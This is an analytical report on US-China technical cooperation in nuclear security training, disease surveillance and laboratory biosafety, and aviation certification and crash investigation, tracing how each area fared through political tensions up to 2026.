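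From 10 to 12 July 2018 the two governments ran a workshop on nuclear smuggling at the Center, their first joint regional workshop on the subject. Border guards, police and technical experts from Mongolia and the five Central Asian republics discussed how to detect and seize smuggled material, manage the crime scene and trace the material's origin. The participants promised to keep working together, according to the State Department's *United States and China Host Regional Counter Nuclear Smuggling Workshop* (2018). That same month, however, the State Department's head of nonproliferation, Christopher Ford, was warning about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, as noted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group*.

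The restrictions on civil nuclear exports followed in October. The Energy Department had already paused applications to transfer nuclear technology to China, out of concern that China would divert it to military use or pass it on. A White House review then produced rules for deciding those applications. Caixin's *Nuclear Power Trial in China Will ‘Not Proceed’* reports that the review found China was stepping up illicit efforts to get nuclear technology, for uses that included submarines, aircraft carriers and floating power plants in the South China Sea. Pan mentions a more specific grievance, that in 2016, the year the Center opened, American prosecutors had charged China General Nuclear, a state-owned reactor company, with acquiring nuclear know-how illegally.

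These rules ended commercial projects such as TerraPower's, but they were not written to end security training. The Department of Energy's *PF 2019-03 U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018), which passed the rules on to the managers of laboratory contracts, describes them as guidance on exports of nuclear technology, equipment and material. The two governments kept working together on nuclear security for at least a few weeks afterwards. By early December 2018, China had taken back more than a kilogram of weapons-usable highly enriched uranium that it had originally supplied to a research reactor in Nigeria. The Energy Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency both took part in the operation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

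Official work on nuclear security ended sometime after the Nigerian operation and before July 2026, when NTI (2026) wrote that strategic competition had "derailed" official engagement. Thorpe likewise describes official channels as "down". Neither government appears to have announced the end, and neither NTI nor Thorpe says which one withdrew.

Part of the decline was planned, because NNSA had promised help with teaching only for the Center's first phase. But Yaegle and colleagues expected the two sides to keep developing courses together, so the plan does not explain a complete stop.

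The export rules may have contributed indirectly. China had valued the cooperation partly for access to American reactor technology, and a single committee handled both energy and security. Once Washington cut back the energy work, China had less reason to continue the security work. In 2014, the United States was cutting off the nuclear energy and science projects that Russia wanted, and several participants at that year's roundtable doubted that it could still keep the security work that it wanted itself. Four years later, the United States took much the same approach to China. However, there is no direct evidence that China reduced its security cooperation in response.

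The pandemic must have stopped any joint courses still running in 2020, because instructors could not travel, but it doesn't explain why the courses failed to resume. NTI (2024) reported that unofficial experts on nuclear security met in person again near Beijing in January 2024. Their host was the Chinese organisation that runs the Center. Officials could also travel by then, and they would have discussed the same subject in the same place, so politics is the most likely reason they stayed away. Perhaps official training faded after 2018, stopped with the pandemic and never restarted because relations were too poor.

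Meanwhile, the United States tightened its restrictions further. In September 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had trained Chinese regulators in the 1980s, suspended shipments to China General Nuclear and called the order an extension of the 2018 rules. In August 2023 the Commerce Department widened its nuclear export controls on China, citing the growth of China's nuclear forces, according to Nuclear News' *Focus on China for new U.S. nuclear export controls* (2023). In June 2025, during the tariff war, the department stopped approving licences for nuclear exports to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Nuclear Giants Concerned About Trump's US-to-China Export License Suspension* (2025). By July 2026, two months after the Beijing summit, that year's thaw in relations had not brought back official security work.

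### What has lasted

The building and its staff have survived. The State Nuclear Security Technology Center has run the complex since 2016, and its deputy director, Wang Yuqing, opened the unofficial meeting there in July 2026. Thorpe says the training continues. The Center stayed open after the American withdrawal because China had owned the site and employed the instructors from the beginning. If NNSA had paid the salaries, the Center would have depended on a yearly decision in Washington.

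It is much harder to tell whether Chinese plants follow the practices taught there. The 2014 roundtable judged that nuclear security in China had "improved significantly" since cooperation began. Hecker also credits the work of the 2000s with significant improvements at civilian sites. These are informed opinions, but many of the people who held them had helped run the cooperation, and the roundtable included Brooks and two NNSA officials. The roundtable also met before the Center opened, so its judgement can't be evidence that the Center works.

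The same experts listed serious weaknesses:

- Many senior Chinese nuclear experts were complacent about terrorism, and some plant managers and employees did not accept the need for strict control of material.
- The newest regulations available dated from 1987 and 1990.
- China still needed a national design basis threat that covered every facility where theft or sabotage could be catastrophic.
- It also needed realistic tests of its defences, including exercises in which a mock force attacks a plant and the guards try to stop it.

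China has worked on at least the second of these, since the experts who met in January 2024 discussed the progress of a new atomic energy law. The last item matters most for judging the Center. Results from mock attacks before and after guards trained there would show whether the training helped, as would tests of how quickly a plant's accountants notice missing material. No such results are public, and a government would have good reason to keep them secret because they would also help thieves find weak points. The available numbers are counts of facilities upgraded and courses held. They show that the two countries did a good deal of work, and it is reasonable to think that some of it made theft harder, but nobody outside China can say by how much.

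The relationship between the governments has fared worst. The joint courses and the supply of equipment stopped, and nothing replaced them. Discussion moved to a Track 2 dialogue that NTI organises with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and, in recent years, the Center's operator. The dialogue began in 2018, while official cooperation was still going on. Its participants have included people whom the lab-to-lab programme lost in 1999. According to NTI (2025), the weapons academy's strategic research centre took part in the October 2025 meeting in Beijing.

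The meeting at the Center on 28 and 29 July 2026 dealt mostly with new technology. Participants discussed using AI to detect intruders, track material in transit and test defences against more realistic threats. They also worried about cyberattacks that use AI and about staff relying on it too much. They agreed that humans must stay involved in every decision made with AI inside a nuclear facility. They concluded that the extra protection needed for small modular reactors would cancel many of the savings from building them in factories with standard parts. Both delegations held that militaries should never attack nuclear facilities.

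Thorpe and NTI present the dialogue as proof that the two countries still agree on a lot. Both have an interest in saying so because NTI runs the dialogue, but the agreement on military attacks, at least, concerned a contentious subject.

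## Disease control and laboratory biosafety

For about 30 years, American disease-control staff helped China detect outbreaks, and China supplied viruses and data that other countries needed for influenza vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted staff to Beijing, an American adviser helped train China's outbreak investigators, specialists taught laboratory safety, and the two countries exchanged virus samples and genetic sequences. Much of this work had shrunk by the time COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, and the pandemic gave the US government reasons to cut more.

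The influenza work had outlasted earlier shocks. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) dates the first formal agreements between the CDC and the Chinese National Influenza Center to 1989, the year of the Tiananmen killings. Staff travelled in both directions from then until 2004, a period that includes the collapse of the lab-to-lab programme in 1999. Like the contacts between reactor regulators, this work did not involve warheads.

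### Building the influenza network

SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, turned a modest exchange into a large one. At the time, China monitored influenza through eight laboratories and 31 hospitals, too few to show which viruses were circulating across the country. The two agencies signed a new agreement in 2004 and another on emerging infections in 2007. That September, the CDC posted its first influenza specialist to China, with a local staff of one to three. By 2014, the influenza monitoring network had 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals. The hospitals report patients with flu-like illness and take specimens, local laboratories test the specimens and grow the viruses, and the national center analyses the viruses and looks for new ones.

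China paid for most of this, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009. The CDC paid for training and particular projects, first by funding the Chinese center directly and later through the World Health Organization (WHO). The two sides agreed from the start that China would soon take over each new component. China owned the facilities and could run them without American money, as was also true of the nuclear security center near Beijing.

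Fifteen staff of the Chinese centre trained in Atlanta, where the CDC is based, for one to 18 months. The centre then lectured to 2,320 people from the network and gave 450 hands-on training. Each year it also tested whether local laboratories could identify influenza correctly. In 2008, 87% of the 31 laboratories tested got every result right. The share fell to 80% the next year, when the test expanded to 367 laboratories, and reached 96% by 2013. These results measure what people could do after the training, and there is no public evidence of this kind for the nuclear centre. But the Chinese centre ran the test, the people reporting the results had run the programme, and Chinese funding paid for much of the improvement.

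The CDC also helped China with public communication during outbreaks. In *Progress in public health risk communication in China*, Frost, Li and colleagues (2019) describe American assistance from 2006 to 2017 and report tangible improvements between SARS and the 2013 H7N9 influenza outbreak. They too worked for the agencies involved.

### Training investigators and laboratory staff

In 2001 the two countries started a programme to train field epidemiologists, who go to the site of an outbreak, find out who is ill and work out how the disease spreads. The United States paid for a resident adviser, a medical epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency. Other US CDC staff worked from the embassy. One early adviser, Robert Fontaine, received a high Chinese honour in 2007 for helping to investigate clusters of unexplained pneumonia, according to Reuters' *Trump administration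 axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*.

*Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* reports that the CDC usually places an adviser for a programme's first few years, after which most programmes continue on their own. In China, the adviser post lasted 18 years. George Conway, who held it from 2012 to 2015, told Reuters that its funding had been tenuous for years because American officials kept debating whether China should pay for its own training.

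Biosafety cooperation was smaller, and its results are harder to judge. The Wuhan Institute of Virology built China's first laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, with French help. Some of its staff trained at the Galveston National Laboratory in Texas, and American and Chinese scientists held joint workshops on laboratory safety. Much of the training covered tacit skills, such as handling a needle or a torn glove in a pressurised suit, which people learn by practising beside someone experienced. In January 2018 American diplomats told Washington that the Wuhan laboratory lacked enough trained technicians. People who suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident have since treated that report as a warning, though it was also an argument for more training. The institute did much of its coronavirus work at lower containment levels, so the level 4 training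 may have had little effect on it.

China passed on some of the training it had received. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the influenza center taught biosafety and diagnosis to 16 people from eight Southeast Asian countries.

### H7N9 and the exchange of viruses

In an outbreak, laboratories abroad need both the virus's genetic sequence and samples of the virus. Scientists can post a sequence online within hours for others to use in designing a test. Laboratories need samples to measure how well existing vaccines and drugs work against the virus, and these have to cross borders under biosafety, transport and customs rules. The exchange between the United States and China has run in both directions. When a new H1N1 influenza virus spread in 2009, the CDC sent the virus's sequence to the Chinese center, which used it to develop test kits for laboratories across China and gave kits to 13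 other countries.

H7N9 is a bird influenza virus that was first found in people in China in early 2013. It kills about 40% of people with known infections but rarely spreads from person to person. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention reported the first human case to the WHO on 31 March 2013, within a week of receiving the specimen. It posted genetic sequences in a database open to researchers abroad and sent viruses to other laboratories in the WHO's influenza network. On 18 April, a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, began work in Beijing and Shanghai. Two epidemiologists from the US CDC helped design studies of who was catching the disease, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning advanced sequencing.

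The exchange also led to vaccines. According to the CDC, laboratories produced candidate vaccine viruses (strains that manufacturers can grow safely) in 2013, and manufacturers used them to make vaccines against the H7N9 viruses then circulating.

The virus returned each winter, and about half of all known infections came in the 2016–17 season. In August 2018, *The New York Times* reported that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year despite persistent requests (Baumgaertner, 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*). The CDC partly contradicted this the next day, saying it had received "a majority" of the samples it had requested and calling the partnership "strong and collaborative" (Fleishman, 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year*). The WHO then said that the CDC had received five H7N9 viruses from China since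 May, and that China had shared 52 influenza viruses of pandemic potential since 2006 (Shan and Wang, 2018, *China sharing virus samples, WHO says*).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The CDC's majority may include samples from the early years of the outbreak, and an anonymous source at the Chinese agency dated the five viruses to July 2018. China probably held back samples from the worst season for about a year, then sent some a few weeks before the *Times* article appeared. The article's claim of a complete refusal looks wrong.

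Fleishman suggested that the trade war might explain the delay. But a delay of more than a year must have begun by the summer of 2017, and the broad American tariffs came in 2018, so they could have prolonged it but not started it. The WHO pointed to increasingly complex rules on moving pathogens, though it did not say that they had caused this delay. Such rules would slow a shipment even between friendly governments.

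Some work on vaccines for the newer strains continued despite the delay. By March 2018 the WHO had identified four candidate viruses for H7N9 vaccines, including one based on a 2016 strain from Guangdong and one on a 2017 strain from Hong Kong, according to the Government of Canada's *Summary of Assessment of Public Health Risk to Canada*.

Human infections then almost disappeared, and China credited a campaign to vaccinate poultry. The joint programme deserves little of the credit, since Shu and colleagues list weak coordination with China's animal-health agencies among its problems. Chinese case counts still reached US agencies. U.S. Right to Know (2025), a group that obtains government records, released an email that circulated among those agencies on 28 October 2019. It listed a total of 1,565 human infections and 615 deaths in China, with no new cases that month. Routine reporting on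 a known disease therefore continued during the tariff dispute, to within about two months of the first reports from Wuhan.

### The cuts before 2020

By then the American office in Beijing had lost most of its staff. The figures below come from the CDC, as reported in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020).

| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
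|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
| Outbreak detection and response | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | no Americans, 5 Chinese |
| HIV/AIDS | 1 American, 10 Chinese | none |

Greenberg and Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* both report that the CDC's staff in China fell from 47 to 14, but it is uncertain when the decline began. Greenberg dates the total of 47 to March 2019, which would put the whole reduction within nine months. Reuters measures it from January 2017, with most of the losses in the two years before March 2020.

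Other agencies left too. The Agriculture Department moved the manager of an animal-disease monitoring programme out of China in 2018, and the National Science Foundation closed its Beijing office that year, along with all its other foreign offices. The US Agency for International Development, which had worked on drug-resistant tuberculosis and malaria in China, closed its office in 2019.

Funding and politics both contributed to the withdrawal. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to strengthen outbreak detection around the world, and that money ran out in 2019. In January 2018 the agency had already told staff that it would reduce the programme to ten countries, not including China. A US official also told Reuters that the White House had pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China because it considered the relationship one-sided.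 An administration official reportedly told the ambassador, Terry Branstad, to "get with the program" when he argued for the American presence.

The post of resident adviser also ended in 2019. Linda Quick, the last adviser, left in July after learning that funding would stop in September. The CDC said it had begun planning the change well before that summer because of China's "excellent technical capability", and had assigned two Chinese employees as mentors to the training programme. This explanation is believable, since the adviser had stayed longer than usual. But the United States considered only whether China still needed a teacher. The adviser was also the only American CDC employee working inside the Chinese agency, and nobody replaced her as a contact there.

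### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan warned colleagues about patients with a new respiratory disease, and local officials soon accused him of spreading rumours. The next day the CDC learned of a cluster of 27 unexplained pneumonia cases in the city. In early January Gao Fu, the head of China's disease-control agency, told the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, that the cause looked like a new coronavirus, according to an American official who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The most important scientific information, the virus's sequence, came on 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist released it through a colleague in Australia without waiting for official permission. Laboratories abroad could then use it to design tests.

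Information about how the disease spread came much later. Chinese officials did not acknowledge that people were infecting one another until 20 January. On 6 January the United States offered to send a CDC team to help answer questions such as how transmissible the virus was, but it was still waiting for permission on 14February. Two American experts entered with a WHO team that worked in China from 16 to 24 February, by which time China had reported more than 75,000 cases. Foreign experts began work 47 days after the first notice of the Wuhan cluster, compared with 18 days after China reported H7N9 to the WHO.

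Experts who worked on the cooperation disagree about why it failed. Some blame the American withdrawal. Bao-Ping Zhu, the resident adviser from 2007 to 2011, said an embedded expert hears of outbreaks early through close relationships with Chinese colleagues, and that governments could have moved much faster if one had been there. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, thought an adviser might have helped. He also said the administration had been telling people, "Don't work with China, they're our rival".

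Others blame Chinese political control. Scott McNabb, a CDC epidemiologist for 20 years, thought the adviser would probably have made little difference because the Chinese government was suppressing information. The CDC also denied that the staff cuts had delayed its knowledge of the outbreak, but it was defending its own decision to make them.

The evidence favours McNabb's explanation for the most damaging failures. The delay over H7N9 samples began in 2017, before most of the staff cuts by Reuters' dates and before all of them by Greenberg's. A full office in Beijing therefore did not guarantee access. American advice on communicating with the public continued until 2017, yet local officials still punished a doctor for giving a warning. The CDC still had an influenza specialist in Beijing and could contact the head of the Chinese agency directly. It wanted to send more people, but China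 would not let them in.

Zhu's argument is stronger for the last days of December and first days of January, when an American with friends among the field investigators might have heard that doctors were falling ill. A few days' warning matters when an infection is spreading fast. But nobody can show that Quick would have heard about the sick doctors, and local officials in Wuhan were keeping information from Beijing too. The two causes also reinforced each other. The development agency said it closed its Beijing office partly because it had "significantly decreased access" to Chinese officials.

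### The dispute over the Wuhan institute

The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the pandemic was first detected, and had received American research money through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a research-related accident. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group said it could not rule out either explanation, and that China had not supplied information the group had requested, including early patients' virus sequences and details of biosafety at the Wuhan laboratories.

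The dispute turned past cooperation into a political liability. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, terminated the EcoHealth grant in April 2020. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, after the institute failed to provide laboratory records the NIH had requested. The NIH has since eliminated foreign subawards, which are payments that American grant holders pass on to partners abroad. That change applied to every country, but it removed the main source of money for joint academic work with China, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026).

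### The Tianjin guidelines

In 2021, while their governments were arguing about Wuhan, Chinese and American scientists finished a shared code of conduct. The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* contain ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research, including how to manage risks during an experiment, train staff and publish results that someone could misuse. Institutions can use the guidelines as a template for their own rules.

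The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines began as a Chinese diplomatic project. According to Tianjin University, China proposed a model code for biological scientists in 2015, and scholars at the university then developed a draft that China and Pakistan put forward together. From January 2021 the university revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* records that the writers stayed in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. That spring, more than 20 researchers and biosecurity experts from 15 countries commented in two online workshops. A State Department office paid for the American project, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health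 Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*.

The project required little of either government. Nobody had to ship a virus, admit a foreign inspector or even get a visa. Each side could also claim something from it, since Washington had helped to shape the text and Beijing could present it to the world. China's ambassador sent the guidelines to the UN secretary-general in September 2021, on the Chinese government's instructions (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). Wang's *South China Morning Post* article, *China proposes global code of conduct*, described them as a Chinese initiative and part of a bid for a bigger role in biosecurity governance.

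Adoption has been much weaker than endorsement. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines in 2021, but its endorsement does not bind its member academies or the laboratories in their countries. *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, published by the partnership, asked the convention's members to endorse the guidelines at a conference in November 2022, but the conference ended without doing so. There appears to be no public register of institutions that have written the guidelines into their own rules, and no study of whether laboratories that use them are safer. The guidelines show that Chinese and American scientists could agree on principles at a very bad time, but they include no way to check whether anyone follows them.

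### What still works in 2026

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, having stopped funding the organisation and recalled all US staff from it during the preceding year. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the WHO's mishandling of a pandemic that "arose out of Wuhan, China" as one reason. The withdrawal damaged an indirect channel between the United States and China, since the CDC and the Chinese influenza centre both belong to the WHO's influenza network and had exchanged viruses through it even while their governments quarrelled.

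The channel has partly survived. In February 2026 CDC scientists joined the WHO's influenza vaccine meeting by video. The US health department said the scientists would share surveillance data and technical expertise, and that taking part did not change the decision to leave the WHO, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The Public's Radio reported that fewer influenza samples than usual had been reaching the CDC before the meeting, and a former official feared that countries would hesitate to share data with a government that had left the WHO. The WHO said that the worldwide fall in samples was slight and that shipments had resumed. Neither report gives the number of samples that now pass between China and the United States.

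Unofficial contact also continues. The health dialogue run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and two institutes at Peking University held its eleventh round in Hangzhou in June 2026. Participants agreed that conditions for cooperation had worsened since July 2025 and that cooperation between the governments had weakened, even as commercial deals in medicine grew. In September, Peking Union Medical College Hospital and the China Medical Board, an American foundation, renewed their medical training agreement for another five years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties, eye global health challenges* (2026). At the same event, a Chinese vice-foreign minister called for deeper cooperation on infectious disease, according to China Daily's *China, US call for deeper health cooperation* (2026).

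The renewed science and technology agreement would allow the governments to exchange influenza data, which gives them a legal basis for at least some of this work, but they have shown little sign of wanting to rebuild the rest. The White House published its account of the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on a web page whose menu still listed "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of results, which includes the channel for AI incidents but nothing on disease control or laboratory safety.

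## Aviation certification and accident investigation

Chinese airlines have bought hundreds of American airliners, so the two countries' aviation regulators have to deal with each other even when their governments quarrel. The regulators have agreed on how to approve aircraft from each other's countries, American companies have helped train Chinese aviation staff, and American investigators take part when an American-built airliner crashes in China. This cooperation has continued through several shocks, but it is lopsided. China routinely approves American airliners, while the United States has never approved a Chinese-designed jet.

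### How one regulator accepts another's approval

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The factory and each aircraft it builds need separate approvals. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that the design meets every applicable rule, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The regulator's engineers check the reports and watch some of the tests, and its pilots fly the aircraft.

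The ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet with up to 90 seats, shows how much work certification can take. China certified it in December 2014, six years after its first flight, and the evidence filled 3,418 reports and 300,000 pages, according to the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015). Tests of the aircraft's strength took three and a half years. A fatigue test simulating 20 years of flying was still running when China issued the certificate, as Wang reported in *Jet closer to market-entry clearance* (2015).

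Before an airline in another country can register the aircraft, that country's regulator must approve the design too. It could repeat all the work, but through validation it accepts many of the first regulator's findings and checks the rest itself. The American regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its counterpart is the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). The FAA (2018) describes three ways for one of them to approve what the other has certified:

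- Acceptance: the second regulator relies on the original approval and issues none of its own. Certain replacement parts qualify.
- Streamlined validation: the second regulator issues its own certificate after an administrative check, within 35 working days of confirming that the application is complete and paid for.
- Technical validation: the second regulator's engineers examine the design. They review the first product of its type in full. For later ones they look only at matters that meet at least one of 15 agreed criteria, such as a significant difference between the two countries' rules.

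Technical validation has no deadline because the second regulator decides how closely to examine the aircraft. It can rely on the first regulator's review of the cabin seats and still examine the flight controls itself, so neither side has to decide whether to trust the other's whole system.

### The agreements and the training

The heads of the two regulators signed the *Agreement for Promotion of Aviation Safety* in Washington on 20 October 2005. It required the regulators to study each other's systems in six areas, from aircraft design to flight simulators. They could write procedures for mutual acceptance in an area only after agreeing that the two systems were "sufficiently equivalent or compatible". Unlike the science and technology agreement, it has no expiry date, but either government can end it with 60 days' notice.

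The regulators took 12 years to reach that finding for aircraft design and production, in the *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017). When the CAAC checks a design against American rules under these procedures, its finding is as valid as the FAA's, and the same applies when the FAA checks a design against Chinese rules. To keep that trust up to date, each regulator audits a sample of the other's approvals, shares the results, and reports changes in its own laws, organisation and key staff. When the two disagree about what a rule means, the regulator that wrote the rule decides. Other disputes go to local managers first and reach the heads of certification only if nobody below them can settle the dispute.

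Either regulator can also end the procedures with 60 days' notice, but work already done under them would remain valid. A political break would therefore not ground aircraft that the regulators had already approved.

China used the negotiations to make the arrangement more equal. Its companies had begun making replacement parts, and the CAAC asked the United States to accept some of them, according to AVM Magazine, a trade publication on aircraft maintenance. The 2017 procedures provide for mutual acceptance of certain parts.

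Training began well before either agreement. From the mid-1990s, Boeing, its European rival Airbus and the FAA trained Chinese aviation staff for free, according to the Marron Institute, a research centre at New York University. In 2004, American aerospace companies and government agencies set up the Aviation Cooperation Program, which organised more training. The companies wanted to sell aircraft and equipment to Chinese airlines, and crashes would have hurt sales. Their funding also made the training less dependent on the US government than the CDC's adviser post in Beijing was.

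### The ARJ21 review

From 2010 to early 2015, the FAA ran a "shadow certification" of the ARJ21, in which it watched the CAAC certify the aircraft under Chinese rules. The FAA was assessing the CAAC, and the review could not give the aircraft an American certificate. Shortly before the review began, the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported that if the CAAC passed, the manufacturer, the state-owned Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), could then apply for an American certificate.

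The FAA inspected 53 randomly chosen tests out of more than 300. It also assessed China's regulations and how well Chinese officials understood American standards. Shen Xiaoming, who led the Chinese certification team, told Wang that the rules specified only the desired outcomes, and that his staff did not know how to design the tests and had to work out each one from scratch. Certifying an airliner normally takes about 80 people, but the CAAC had fewer than 70 for its next one, the larger C919. It spent 13 million yuan, about $2 million, on training five test pilots in the United States. The test team also waited four years in China for suitable icing conditions.

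The review ended without the endorsement China wanted. *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* (Govindasamy and Miller, 2015) reported that the regulators had clashed the year before over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to COMAC thought the FAA was too rigid and stalling partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA answered that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the review, and that COMAC planned a later version that would meet American standards.

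The FAA's answer is consistent with how it describes shadow certifications in general, but it doesn't explain why the review ended when it did. The technical explanation has better support than the political one. Shen describes a regulator that was short of staff and doing everything for the first time, while the claim of stalling comes from anonymous sources on one side. American companies also supplied parts for the ARJ21 and would have gained from exports, so not all commercial interests favored delay.

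The review probably helped produce the 2017 procedures. The FAA says an agreement of this kind follows a joint evaluation lasting several years, and in January 2015 Shen expected the two regulators to sign one once the review was complete. The CAAC also gained experience it could use on the C919.

But the FAA still wanted to do its own checks on most of China's work on large aircraft. Its *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) lists the subjects on which it was not yet ready to rely on the CAAC. For large aircraft, the list covers every rule on flight performance and handling, and most of those on engine installation and equipment. It includes only 11 provisions on structural strength and leaves out many rules on seats, emergency exits and cabin fires. The list is also shorter for small propeller aircraft. The FAA had already approved one such aircraft, the Chinese Y12,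 so its confidence may have grown with each project the regulators finished together.

COMAC has since sought Western approval for the C919 mainly in Europe. European test pilots were finishing their flights in July 2026 and had found no major hardware risks, according to anonymous sources in Chen's *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (2026). It was still unclear when the aircraft would be certified.

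COMAC sells to countries that accept Chinese approval. The ARJ21, now called the C909, flies for airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam, and Air Cambodia signed an agreement for 20 in July 2026 (Wu, *Beyond Western Validation*, 2026). Other buyers are more cautious. An executive at Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that Western certification would improve the C919's chances (Chen, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*, 2026).

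COMAC's president said in October 2026 that the C909 had safely carried more than 41 million passengers (Yan, 2026). With at most 90 seats per aircraft, that is at least 450,000 flights. Modern airliners have fewer than one fatal crash per million flights, so even a somewhat more dangerous aircraft could easily have made that many flights without one. The C909's record is encouraging, but it can't show that the Chinese approval was as rigorous as an American one would have been.

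### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a flight-control system reacted to false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China, like other countries, had relied on the FAA's approval of the aircraft. On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, the CAAC became the first national regulator to ground it. The FAA told airlines the same day that the aircraft was airworthy, then grounded it two days later.

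Two similar crashes of a new model within five months were reason enough for the CAAC to ground the MAX, and European regulators also grounded it before the FAA did. Some people still suspected a political motive because the tariff dispute was under way. The FAA and the CAAC kept working together. The FAA invited the CAAC and eight other foreign authorities to join a review of how it had certified the MAX, and the group reported that October.

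The FAA cleared a corrected MAX to fly in November 2020, and Europe followed in January 2021. The CAAC approved the changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, and Boeing did not resume deliveries to China until January 2024. The CAAC's approval may have come later because it was doing its own checks. The delays after that are harder to explain on engineering grounds, because the CAAC had already accepted the repair. The pandemic had cut demand for flights and relations with Washington were poor, but the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

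The MAX also exposed a weakness of mutual acceptance. When many regulators rely on one approval, they all inherit its mistakes. Passengers everywhere benefit from a second regulator with the skill to disagree, and by 2019 China had one that was willing to act before the FAA did.

### The China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800, an older model than the MAX, dived into a hillside in southern China and killed all 132 people on board. Under the international convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed and built the aircraft has a right to take part. The US National Transportation Safety Board therefore sent a team, with advisers from Boeing and the FAA. China admitted them within two weeks, although its borders were closed to most foreigners because of the pandemic. The board's laboratory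 in Washington helped recover data from the damaged cockpit voice recorder.

Two years earlier, foreign experts had waited 47 days to begin work on COVID-19 in China. The cases differ in many ways, especially in that the crash threatened the Chinese government less than the epidemic did. But in aviation, a standing rule had already settled which foreign experts could come, before anyone knew what had happened or who might be to blame.

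The rule was much less effective at getting the findings published. The press article *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* explains that the convention calls for a preliminary report within 30 days. The CAAC released a summary on time, but it gave no cause. The CAAC's short statements on the first two anniversaries reported no fault in the aircraft before take-off and did not explain the dive. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that, according to American officials' early assessment, someone in the cockpit had put the aircraft into the dive. The international rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but they give other countries no way to compel one. *House Panel Calls for Ban on FAA Certification of Chinese Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that China had still not released its findings in November 2026.

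Access probably met Boeing's and the FAA's most urgent need. Airlines fly thousands of 737-800s, and American investigators who saw the data could have warned of a defect. The FAA ordered no emergency repairs, which suggests the investigators found no defect. Airlines and the public still don't know what happened, so they can't learn from it.

### The trade conflict

The tariff war of 2025 disrupted the aircraft trade. In April, when both countries' tariffs had passed 100%, Chinese airlines stopped taking Boeing aircraft, and Boeing flew some finished jets back from China to Seattle. Deliveries resumed in June, after a truce. In late May, the United States suspended exports of some aviation technology to COMAC, including engines for the C919, and lifted the suspension in early July.

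Each interruption lasted about two months or less. Both governments were hurting their own companies, because Chinese airlines needed aircraft, Boeing needed customers, and COMAC could not complete the C919 without its Western engines. Neither government appears to have given notice to end the safety agreement. The FAA (2025) had updated its instructions for American manufacturers seeking Chinese approval that January, which suggests the procedures were still in ordinary use shortly before the tariffs rose.

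On 19 November 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommended in *Investigation Details How Western Government Policy Enabled China's Rise in the Skies* (2026) that the FAA stop certifying Chinese-made aircraft. The committee was mainly worried that American and European companies had passed on technology with military uses, through deals it acknowledged were lawful. It also criticised China's lack of openness about safety and, as Ryan notes, cited the unpublished China Eastern findings. The state-run Global Times reported in *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification* (Chu, 2026) that Chinese experts accused American politicians of politicising technical cooperation.

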